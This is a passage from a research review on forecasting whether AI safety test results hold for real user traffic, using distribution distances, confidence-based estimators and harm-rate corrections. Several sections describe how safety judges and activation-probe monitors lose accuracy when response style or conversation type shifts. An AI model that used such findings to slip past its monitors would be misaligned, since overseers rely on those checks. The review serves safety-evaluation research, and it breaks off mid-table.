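Divergence tracked the source drop moderately well on the two sentiment tasks and hardly at all on the other five. It was also of little use for predicting which tasks would have large drops. Average divergence between datasets was slightly higher for question answering (0.30) than for aspect-based sentiment (0.27), but the average drop was 0.6 points for question answering and 23 points for aspect-based sentiment. For ordinary sentiment, the correlation of 0.43 is well below the 0.71 that Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues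 found with the same divergence, but it lies inside the interval around their figure, so both results could reflect the same underlying relationship.

The difficulty gap did much better on most tasks. This is partly arithmetic, because the source drop includes the difficulty gap, so the two must move together where target drops vary little. Still, the result means that most of the variation in source drops came from some datasets being harder than others. An evaluator wants to predict the source drop because, like the transfer gap, it compares one model's results on two sets of inputs. Measuring the target drop, which divergence predicted better, requires a second model trained on deployment data.

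An evaluator needs labels from deployment to measure the difficulty gap. Calderon and colleagues conclude that predicting performance on the target requires some knowledge of it, such as a small labelled sample.

They also tested large language models, including GPT-4, that received four worked examples in the prompt instead of training on the source. For these models, the shift was between the dataset that supplied the examples and the one that supplied the question. Correlations between divergence and source drop ranged from −0.04 to 0.20. Because of the cost, these tests used only three datasets per task, which gives six pairs per model. With so few pairs, even a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.93, so the low values are weak evidence that distance is useless for such models.

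In one study, distance also failed to predict which training method would give the highest accuracy. Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, used four methods to train BERT on Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested it on reviews of another, across 12 pairs of product types. They computed the proxy A-distance from each trained model's own embeddings. The method designed to make source and target indistinguishable reduced the distance but had the lowest average accuracy, 87.7%. Their own method had the highest, 91.7%, although its distance was about the same as for plain training on the source, which reached 89.9%.

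This comparison has only four points, each an average over the 12 pairs, so it does not show whether distance could rank the pairs for a single model. It suggests that distances computed from two models' own embeddings are not comparable. If test and user prompts are closer together in the embeddings of a developer's new model than in those of the old one, that is not evidence that the new model's test results will transfer better.

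AutoEval, which Deng and Zheng introduced in 2021, estimates a model's accuracy on new images from the Fréchet distance between those images and the training images in the model's feature space. The usual procedure is to create many altered datasets with known labels, fit a regression of accuracy on distance, and use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data.

In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023), Xie, Wei and colleagues tested whether distribution distance predicts accuracy. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and applied it to versions of the images corrupted in several ways and at different severities. Two corrupted sets had almost identical Fréchet distances from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the classifier was right on 61% of one and 47% of the other. With MMD, its accuracy was 67% on a set at a distance of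 87.63 and 48% on a set at 88.35.

These are selected examples, so distance could still track accuracy across the full collection. But a forecast based only on the Fréchet distance must give the first two sets nearly the same accuracy, so it will be wrong by at least about seven points on one or both of them. With MMD, this minimum error is about nine points.

### Why the results disagree

Correlations tend to be high when every shift is a stronger or weaker version of the same change. For example, if blurring images lowers a classifier's accuracy by 2 points per unit of distance and adding noise lowers it by 6, each kind of corruption taken alone gives a perfect correlation at distances of 1 to 5. Pooling the two lowers the correlation to 0.65, and the best single line predicts a drop of 20 points at distance 5, where the true drops are 10 and 30. Adding a third change that doesn't affect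 accuracy, such as a coloured border, lowers the correlation to 0.41. This may be why OTDD did better on one altered image collection than across separate collections. User traffic probably differs from a safety test in many ways at once, including topic, language, length and intent, and each could change performance by a different amount per unit of distance.

Studies also differ in whether they predict the drop or the raw performance. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2020), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits*, compared five distances with raw accuracy on 16 types of review. The correlations ranged in strength from 0.39 to 0.79, and cosine distance had the strongest. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, who predicted the drop, took their five types of review from the same collection and found a correlation of −0.01 for cosine distance. The two studies also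 used different models, and Guo and colleagues compared the average embeddings of two datasets, while Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared individual texts. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from predicting raw accuracy. A result for cosine distance evidently does not carry over to a study that calculates it differently.

Most of these distances are symmetric, meaning they are the same from A to B as from B to A, but performance can depend on the direction. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, plain BERT scored 91.8% on kitchen appliances after training on books, and 88.2% on books after training on kitchen appliances. No symmetric distance can predict the difficulty gap, because the gap changes sign when source and target are swapped.

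In all these studies, the model was trained on the source data. A model usually does best on data like its training data, so its score tends to fall as the data move away from the source, and even a crude distance can detect this. The prompts in a safety test, however, are not necessarily closer to the model's training data than users' prompts are, and developers often choose them because they are hard. The harm rate may therefore fall with distance from the test, as OpenAI's forecasts for sexual content in ChatGPT illustrate. This makes a positive correlation between distance and performance drop on labelled tasks weak evidence that harm rises with distance from a safety test.

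Forecasting a performance drop is also a harder test of a distance than choosing a source dataset or ranking test suites. In the OTDD tests, the model trained on labelled target examples before the final measurement, whereas a laboratory considering a release needs to predict how a fixed model will behave on inputs for which the laboratory has no verdicts. The tests by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues are better evidence for that purpose, but they support only rough forecasts.

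Finally, a distance computed from data alone is the same for every model, so it cannot predict which models will lose more accuracy. Marshall and colleagues tested three name-finding systems on the same move from news to Wikipedia. The systems lost 14, 22 and 36 points on the task's standard accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 100. The last two had scored almost the same on news, at 88.8 and 88.1, so the difference could not have been predicted from their test scores either.

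Alvarez-Melis and Fusi left the model and the measure of error out of OTDD so that the distance would apply to any model. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues, 2024) shows the drawback of this choice for systems that predict some quantities and then use the predictions to make a decision. The paper measures regret, which is how much worse the decision is than the best possible one.

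In the paper's simplest example, the system predicts the value of several items and picks the best. Two possible training datasets have the same OTDD from the target, but a model trained on the first always picks the right item and has zero regret, while a model trained on the second has a regret of about 4. In the first dataset, value rises with the single input feature, so the model learns to pick the item with the highest feature value, which is also the right choice in the target. The model trained on the second dataset learns the opposite rule. OTDD doesn't capture this difference because it measures how far the values have moved, while regret depends on whether the best item has changed.

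Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues added a third term to the transport cost, the difference in quality between the decisions attached to two examples. They compared distances with regret on three tasks. Including decisions clearly improved the correlation for picking the best items and for finding the lowest-cost path across a map. It made little difference for the third task, ordering stock, because the best decision depended closely on the label, which OTDD already included.

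They also kept the map data and the shifts the same but changed the goal from finding the lowest-cost path to finding one that was both low-cost and short. The shifts then reduced performance less. OTDD was the same for both goals, but the distance that included decisions changed with the goal.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because, for the strongest results, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues chose the weights on features, labels and decisions to maximise the same correlation they reported. On the map task, however, fixed weights also beat ordinary OTDD once the target sample had at least 30 examples. The correlation became erratic with the largest of the five networks they tried, probably because that network had too little data to train reliably.

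The equivalent for a safety evaluation would be a fixed penalty for matching a harmful example with an acceptable one. If the verdicts came from an earlier model, the distance would still miss any change in behaviour between that model and the new one. The evaluator would also need to set the penalty's size using past releases, then test the distance on different releases.

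## Predicting errors from the model's own outputs

A distance between two sets of prompts does not depend on which model a laboratory plans to release. Other methods run the model on deployment inputs and examine its outputs. Like distance measures, these methods need no deployment labels. Researchers developed most of them for classifiers, which assign a probability to each label on a fixed list. The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

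### Difference of confidences

If a classifier's confidence were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence on any dataset would equal its accuracy there, but classifiers tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this with the difference of confidences (DoC), which is average confidence on the test data minus average confidence on the new data. The simplest version predicts accuracy on the new data by subtracting DoC from the test accuracy. If a classifier has 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on the test data, and 84% average confidence in deployment, its predicted accuracy in deployment is 90 − (94 − 84) = 80%. This assumes that the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets.

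Guillory and colleagues compared DoC with input distances, using 12 image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each measure, they fitted a regression line using artificially corrupted images, then predicted accuracy on natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. Assuming no drop in accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Average confidence alone reduced this to 9.2 points, and DoC reduced it to 5.0. Among the input distances, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) had an error of 10 points, Fréchet distance also did worse than average confidence, and proxy A-distance did not significantly improve on assuming no drop.

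On new kinds of artificial corruption, however, Fréchet distance did as well as DoC, with an error of 3.9 points. The input distances therefore worked when the new shift resembled the ones used to fit the line, but a laboratory can't assume that it will.

DoC also performed poorly on ImageNet-A, with an average error of 39 points. The designers of ImageNet-A selected its photographs because a classifier got them wrong. Difficult safety prompts are selected in a similar way, but in a safety evaluation they make up the labelled test rather than the unlabelled deployment data.

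### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replace the average with a threshold. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps:

1. On labelled test data, find the threshold t for which the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. On deployment data, predict that the error rate is the share of inputs with confidence below t.

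If a classifier is wrong on 10% of test inputs and has confidence below 0.7 on 10% of them, the threshold t is 0.7. If 25% of deployment inputs fall below 0.7, the predicted error rate is 25%. The prediction is correct as long as the share of deployment inputs below the threshold equals the share the classifier gets wrong, even if they aren't the same inputs.

Garg and colleagues found that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of a class, such as huskies for a classifier trained on retrievers as its only dogs. On one such collection its average error was 18 points, still lower than DoC's 29.

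They also proved that no estimator works for every kind of shift. Labelled test data and unlabelled deployment inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if a further assumption specifies how labels depend on inputs there. Estimates of harm rates can depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose 24% of test prompts are about medicine, and the model responds harmfully to 25% of these and about 5% of the others, for an overall harm rate of 10%. Among users, 40% of prompts are about medicine. Under covariate shift, the harm rate for each topic stays the same, so the overall rate among users is 13%.

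Under label shift, harmful cases become more or less common, but the mix of topics within harmful cases and within acceptable cases stays the same. In the test, 60% of harmful cases and 20% of acceptable ones are about medicine. If 40% of users' prompts are about medicine, half of all cases in deployment must be harmful. The data are the same under both assumptions, so the laboratory can't use them to tell whether the harm rate is 13% or 50%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance without labels still mostly relies on strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

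### Optimal transport on predicted labels

Confidence-based estimates are often too optimistic because they use the classifier's own predictions as their reference. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, use the true labels from the test data instead. Their estimate, confidence optimal transport (COT), is the Wasserstein distance between the classifier's predicted probabilities on deployment inputs and those labels. The distance between a single prediction and a label is the largest difference in probability for any class.

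For example, suppose a task has two equally common labels, A and B, and a classifier answers A with 90% confidence on every deployment input. Average confidence implies an error rate of 10%. COT must match half of the predictions to label B, at a distance of 0.9 each, and the other half to A, at a distance of 0.1 each. The average distance, 0.5, gives a predicted error rate of 50%, which is correct if the labels are still equally common in deployment.

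Lu and colleagues also tested COTT, a version with a threshold on the costs. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points.

| New data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Unfamiliar subtypes (Entity-30) | 27.6 | 26.8 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Unfamiliar subtypes (Nonliving-26) | 31.4 | 30.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
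| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COTT did worst on the online comments, where it overestimated the error because the mix of labels had changed. Both transport methods assume this mix stays the same. If the labels are "harmful" and "acceptable" verdicts on a model's responses, that amounts to assuming the transfer gap is zero.

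### Accuracy on the line

Even if a model's accuracy changes in deployment, the ranking of models may not. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } P)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } Q)+b$$

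Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With a = 1 and b = −0.6, models with 90% and 95% test accuracy would drop to about 75% and 85% in deployment but keep their ranking. Across 1,060 models trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. The bounds from domain-adaptation theory don't predict this pattern, because they only limit how far the two accuracies can differ.

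Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images reduced the share of variation that ordinary accuracy explained to 44%, and one way of splitting a set of wildlife photographs also weakened the trend. Models with different pretraining sometimes followed a different line. In their theoretical model, the relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that with enough wrong labels in the training data and misleading features, models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy after the shift.

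When a laboratory compares two releases, their safety ranking may not carry over in this way, because difficult prompts are often chosen based on earlier models' failures. In OpenAI's figures for sexual content, the ranking of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reversed between difficult prompts and forecast traffic, though both differences were small.

Fitting the line normally requires deployment labels, but agreement between models can replace them. When accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer often follow nearly the same line, and these rates can be measured without labels. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies this method to language models fine-tuned to answer questions. On questions about Reddit posts, the estimates were off by about 3.5% of the true score, compared with 19% for ATC. The method was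 unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning, and the study did not cover long answers.

Agreement between models is also misleading when they share mistakes. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that excess agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models, whereas a human reader's agreement with other readers was 0.040.

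*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten label-free estimators rank models by accuracy, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Nine of the ten had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none did on portraits of blond men. The classifiers had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently labelled these men as not blond. On chest X-rays from a subgroup of patients, the correlation was 0.05 for ATC, −0.53 for agreement and −0.85 for COTT, so choosing a model by COTT would have been worse than choosing at random. To address confident mistakes, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's predictions with those of an outside model, then compares the model's own predictions with the combined ones. This should help if the outside model doesn't make the same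 mistakes.

### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's data is at most a chosen margin m below its accuracy on the test set. For each input, it computes 12 signals from the classifier's output, including its confidence, the entropy of its probabilities and the gap between its top two choices. A logistic regression, fitted on a separate set of labelled data, converts these signals into a probability that the prediction is correct.

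The filter then runs a non-inferiority test to compare the average probability on the test data with the average on the user's data. The starting hypothesis is that the user's average is lower by more than m. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data reject this hypothesis; otherwise it returns "inconclusive". This suits a safety case because a sample that is too small does not count as evidence of safety.

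Accuracy fell by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, and the filter with m = 0 did not return "suitable" in any of those cases. The experiments reused three trained models and 46 slices of user data, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

The filter's limit on false approvals requires knowing the average error of the estimated probabilities on both datasets. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring this error on a small labelled sample from the user and adjusting the margin. If the margin m is 2 points and the estimates are 1 point too high on the test and 4 points too high on the user's data, the adjusted margin is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the estimated accuracy must be at least 1 point higher on the user's data than on the test. The method doesn't cover label shift. Pouget and colleagues also exclude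 safety-critical uses in which individual failures matter more than the average.

### From accuracy to harm

Some methods estimate a language model's confidence from its own outputs. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence, its later assessment of its own answer, and the agreement between repeated answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that agreement between repeated answers tracks correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset. But these methods estimate whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe. A model can be confident in its instructions for making a poison, which are more dangerous if they are correct.

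A safety version would need a score for how likely a response is to be harmful. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts this from the model's internal states, using verdicts from three other language models as labels. These judges often disagreed. On 550 prompts from one safety benchmark, Qwen3-8B's harm rate was 1.6% if all three judges had to call a response harmful, 8.4% if two did, and 16.7% if one was enough. *ForeSight*'s main experiments used only unanimous verdicts, which probably made the prediction task easier than it would be on real traffic.

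Judges can also become less accurate when the responses change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many judges were close to random guessing on responses to adversarial attacks. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If a judge missed 10% of harmful responses from an old model and 34% from a new one, the measured harm rate would fall by 27% even if both models produced harmful responses at the same rate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better at recognising violent content.

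Small judging errors matter more when harm is rare. Consider a judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of acceptable ones (its false-alarm rate). If 0.05% of responses to users are harmful, the judge flags about 1.04% of all responses, and only about 4% of those are harmful. The laboratory can recover the true rate of harm by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of responses flagged, then dividing by the difference between the two flagging rates: (1.0445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.05%. But if the false-alarm rate among users is 1.1% and the laboratory still assumes 1%, the same calculation gives 0.16%, more than three times the true rate.

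*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns against another correction, which assumes that flagged responses are as likely to be harmful in one dataset as in the other, and that the same holds for unflagged responses. In a test where 10% of responses are harmful, 91% of this judge's flagged responses and 1.1% of its unflagged ones are harmful. Applying those percentages to users' conversations would give a harm rate of about 2%, roughly forty times the true rate.

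Agreement between models is also less informative when failures are rare. If two models each respond harmfully to 1% of prompts, they disagree on about 2% when their failures are independent and on none when they fail on the same prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that at least one of seven models responded harmfully to 509 of 6,000 prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. On 43 prompts, Google's three Gemma models all failed and no others did. A developer therefore can't assume that another company's model will fail on the same prompts as its own.

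Some factors that affect harm, such as a user's age, may not appear in the conversation. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that ignoring variables a model can't infer from the text can make performance estimates too optimistic.

A laboratory could still use a non-inferiority test, with estimated probabilities of harm in place of correctness. But if the test harm rate is 0.05% and the margin is 0.05 percentage points, an error of 0.05 points in the average estimate would be as large as the margin. At that rate, checking the estimates against 10,000 randomly chosen user conversations would find only about five harmful responses, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.02% and 0.12%.

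The scores may be more useful for deciding which conversations people should review. If the judge above kept its accuracy, 10,000 flagged conversations would contain about 430 harmful responses. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of unflagged conversations. The judge misses a tenth of harmful responses, and it could miss a much larger share of any kind that was absent from the test.

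## Measured distances between safety tests and user traffic

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. For language models, researchers have measured how far two safety tests are from real users' prompts, and have compared shifts in prompts with changes in the quality or safety of responses. But as of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured the distance between a safety test and user traffic and compared that distance with the transfer gap.

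### Two benchmarks and ordinary chat

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. She turned each prompt into a vector in two ways, from its word frequencies and with a small embedding model, and got similar results. The average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 between benchmark prompts and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and users' prompts.

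This comparison mostly shows that the benchmark prompts are alike. Users write about so many subjects that two random user prompts are probably not very similar either, although they come from the same distribution. Kaur does not report how similar they are.

Kaur also computed the sliced Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compare the distributions more directly. The distances were 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and users' prompts, and 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks, so AdvBench is about as far from HarmBench as both are from ordinary chat. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a "narrow, partially redundant region" of adversarial prompts. The high similarity within the benchmarks supports "narrow", but largely redundant benchmarks would probably be closer to each other than to users' prompts.

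Kaur doesn't say which distance measure she used, and she gives neither a noise floor nor confidence intervals. For embeddings of length one, her similarities imply that the average benchmark prompt and the average user prompt are at least 0.31 apart. Slicing in 384 dimensions, the size of her embeddings, shrinks a shift to about 4% of its length, or 0.013 here, so her figures look like sliced distances. If they are, the noise floor for samples of these sizes would be about 0.003 or 0.004, and the separation from ordinary chat is almost certainly real. Without confidence intervals, an evaluator can't tell which benchmark is closer to ordinary chat.

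Kaur did not run a model on either set of prompts, so there is no transfer gap to compare with these distances. The distances do make it harder to defend the assumption that a clean test result will hold in deployment, at least for claims about ordinary use.

### Attackers and other small parts of traffic

Besides ordinary use, Kaur's list of deployment traffic includes requests that resemble misuse, deliberate attacks, and variants of both that use other languages, encodings or role play. A benchmark could be far from ordinary chat and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Her template for reporting safety tests therefore includes the distance to each component of deployment traffic, not a single overall distance.

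A single distance between a test and deployment traffic can be misleading because it weights each type of prompt by how common it is, while harm may be concentrated in a rare type. Suppose 99.9% of deployment prompts are ordinary, with a harm rate of 0.001%, and 0.1% are attacks, with a harm rate of 10%. The overall harm rate is about 0.011%, and attacks account for 91% of the harm. If D is the Wasserstein distance between ordinary prompts and attacks, a test made up only of ordinary prompts is 0.001 × D from deployment traffic, and a test made up only of attacks is 0.999 × D from it. The ordinary test is 999 times closer, but it would give a harm rate of 0.001%, an eleventh of the true rate, because it omits the attacks. The attack test would give 10%, about 900 times the true rate.

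Distance is just as insensitive to changes over time. If attacks doubled to 0.2% of traffic, the overall harm rate would nearly double, to about 0.021%, but the Wasserstein distance between the old and new traffic would be only 0.1% of D. In the earlier 768-dimensional illustration, each sample would need about 400,000 prompts to bring the MMD's noise floor down to the size of this change.

To follow Kaur's advice, a developer needs samples of each component, and attacks are the hardest to get. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and thinks building one is a higher priority than enlarging existing benchmarks. A developer can search its own logs, but if attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, 10,000 random conversations will contain about ten attacks. The distance to such a small sample would have a very high noise floor. Attackers also adapt to each new model, so attacks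 on the previous model may not be representative of attacks on the new one.

Harm is concentrated even among the malicious prompts, so separating them out would not be enough. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 8.5% of all prompts (509) led any of the seven models to respond harmfully. At least 84% of the malicious prompts therefore got safe responses from every model. A test could closely match the topics and wording of real attacks and still contain too few of the prompts that elicit harmful responses.

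Components also differ in how serious their failures are. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is among users. Their figures for Claude 3 Haiku and WildChat give about 900 failures per 100,000 queries for sexual content, 150 for violence and extremism, 7 for hate, and 1 for self-harm. If a laboratory judged one self-harm failure to be as serious as a thousand sexual-content failures, self-harm would be the larger risk. But self-harm prompts are so rare that a test could leave them out with almost no effect on its distance from traffic. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

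### Shifts among real users' prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (April 2026) compares distribution distances with performance across many natural shifts, but it has no safety tests. Its framework, LENS, uses first messages and replies from English conversations in WildChat. The researchers divided these by time, place and user group, with groups based on how early people started using the chatbot and how heavily they used it. This gave 192 settings, each pairing a training set with evaluation prompts from a different period, place or group.

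The researchers fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, for 81 models in total. In each setting, they compared a model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the period, place or group of the evaluation prompts. GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer to each of 100 prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won.

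The table gives averages over the three base models. MAUVE is the closeness score described earlier, where 1 means identical. The random baseline comes from 72 pairs of samples drawn from all the English prompts.

| Type of shift | Settings | MAUVE | Loss rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
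| Random baseline | 72 | 0.96 | not reported | not reported |

In the time settings, shift and loss rate both grew with the number of months between the training data and the evaluation prompts. The tendency was similar for place. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually close (MAUVE 0.54), and a model trained on one and tested on the other lost 77% of comparisons, against an average of 88% for place.

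Across types of shift, a larger distance did not always mean a higher loss rate. Shifts between user groups were smaller than shifts over time, but their loss rate was about twice as high. Prompts from different places were much further apart than prompts from different user groups, yet the loss rates were nearly equal. The Tokyo–California pair had the same MAUVE as the average time shift, but its loss rate was 77%, compared with 44% for the time shift. A laboratory that fitted a line to the time settings would therefore have badly underestimated the loss rate for new user groups.

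User groups were also the smallest shift by three other measures: BLEU, which counts shared phrases; the Δ-score, which estimates how typical the new prompts are of the old ones; and perplexity, which measures how improbable the new prompts are under the fine-tuned model. By perplexity, user groups were even closer than the random samples.

Some of the mismatch may come from the design. In the time settings, the model and its oracle drew on overlapping data. For example, a model trained on months 0 to 2 and tested on month 5 was compared with an oracle trained on months 0 to 5. Half of the oracle's data came from the model's training months, and only a sixth came from month 5. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's data came from the target group or place, which gave the oracle a larger advantage. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates, so an oracle may have trained on near copies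 of its evaluation prompts, even though the researchers removed exact duplicates.

The loss rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline for two models trained on similar data. In the time settings, about 16% of comparisons were ties, so two equally good models would each win about 42%. The observed split of 44% to 37% is not far from that. A loss rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answer was, so the average loss rate of 73% across all settings does not mean that quality fell by 73%.

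These results concern the quality of answers after fine-tuning, not safety. The researchers used a version of WildChat without toxic conversations and had GPT-4o judge qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. They measured the distance from training data to users' prompts, but a safety evaluator needs the distance from a test to those prompts.

### Distance and measured safety

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, report distances alongside harm rates. They trained three models that lacked safety guardrails to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, then tested them on the harmful prompts in AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI. To measure how far each test's prompts were from the training prompts, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart. They report its AUC, the probability that it scores a random test prompt above a random training prompt. An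 AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two sets perfectly.

The table shows harm rates after standard training, except in the last column, which gives the rates for Qwen3-8B after training with the researchers' method. This method presents the training examples in stages, from easy to hard.

| Test | AUC | Llama-3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, staged |
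|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 15.6% | 2.1% | 45.9% | 9.7% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 35.2% | 18.4% |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 22.1% | 10.9% | 33.3% | 11.8% |

AdvBench was furthest from the training prompts, but it had the lowest harm rate on two of the models and the highest on the third. Staged training changed its harm rate on the third model from the highest to the lowest, although the prompts, and therefore the distances, stayed the same. Three tests are too few to rule out a relationship between distance and harm rate, and Qwen's AdvBench rate varied by about 10 points between training runs. All three AUCs are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room to rank the tests by distance. Comparing two halves of the training data gave an AUC of 0.503, close to chance, so the shifts are clearly real.

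A simpler measure, the share of training prompts in each category of harm, did somewhat better. After standard training, the models responded harmfully to 29.7% of prompts in categories that made up less than 5% of the training data, and to 16.5% of prompts in the other categories. But rates varied widely among the rare categories. The models responded harmfully to 42.3% of requests for unqualified professional advice, which were 1.3% of training prompts, and to none of the requests involving child sexual abuse, which were 0.9%. As in LENS, all these distances are between training data and a test, not between a test and user traffic.

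A related problem is whether a safety monitor still works on new kinds of conversation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect those that could lead to serious harm. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The average AUC was above 0.99 on new synthetic conversations and about 0.92 on six other datasets. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of word frequencies from the training data was 0.02 for the new synthetic conversations and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the other datasets, so the larger shift coincided with a lower AUC.

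Among the six datasets, however, the probes did not always perform better where the divergence was smaller. Their AUC was 0.95 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, which had a divergence of 1.77, but only 0.90 on the Aya Redteaming prompts, which had a divergence of 0.82. This may be due more to the labels than to the shift. Human annotators agreed on 80% of the HH-RLHF sample but only 58% of the Aya sample, where many judgements depended on cultural knowledge. The order of the two datasets also depends on the measure. Average perplexity was 10.43 for the synthetic conversations, 14.98 for Aya and 6.28 for HH-RLHF, which puts Aya slightly further from the synthetic conversations than HH-RLHF.

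McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes. For a developer who can label that many, doing so is probably a better use of effort than refining the distance measure. However, the probes detect risky situations, and their accuracy doesn't measure how often a model responds harmfully in those situations.

New prompts can also affect some models very differently from others. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated safety prompts drawing on records of real AI incidents, then compared each model's results with its average on nine existing safety tests. Llama 3.3-70B's rate of safe responses fell from 93.8% to 51.7%, Claude 3.5's stayed at 99.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. No single distance between the old and new prompts could predict changes ranging from −42 to +13.5 points.

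Model rankings on the old and new tests were almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of −0.02, where 1 means the same order. But two of the nine old tests measured whether a model's output contained harmful language, not whether it refused harmful requests. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation was 0.67. An apparent failure to transfer can therefore come partly from comparing tests that measure different things.

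Deniz and colleagues used embedding distance only to select new prompts that were unlike the old ones. They also selected prompts that were difficult and that divided the models, so one can't attribute the changes to distance. The prompts came from a generator, not from users, so the new results don't measure harm rates in deployment.

### Language as a distance

Most safety tests are in English, so a natural measure of distance is how much a user's language differs from English. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) claim that safety training weakens as this linguistic distance grows. They machine-translated 280 harmful English prompts into five Indian languages, had fluent students check the translations, and gave the English and translated prompts to three models. Another model judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

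| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
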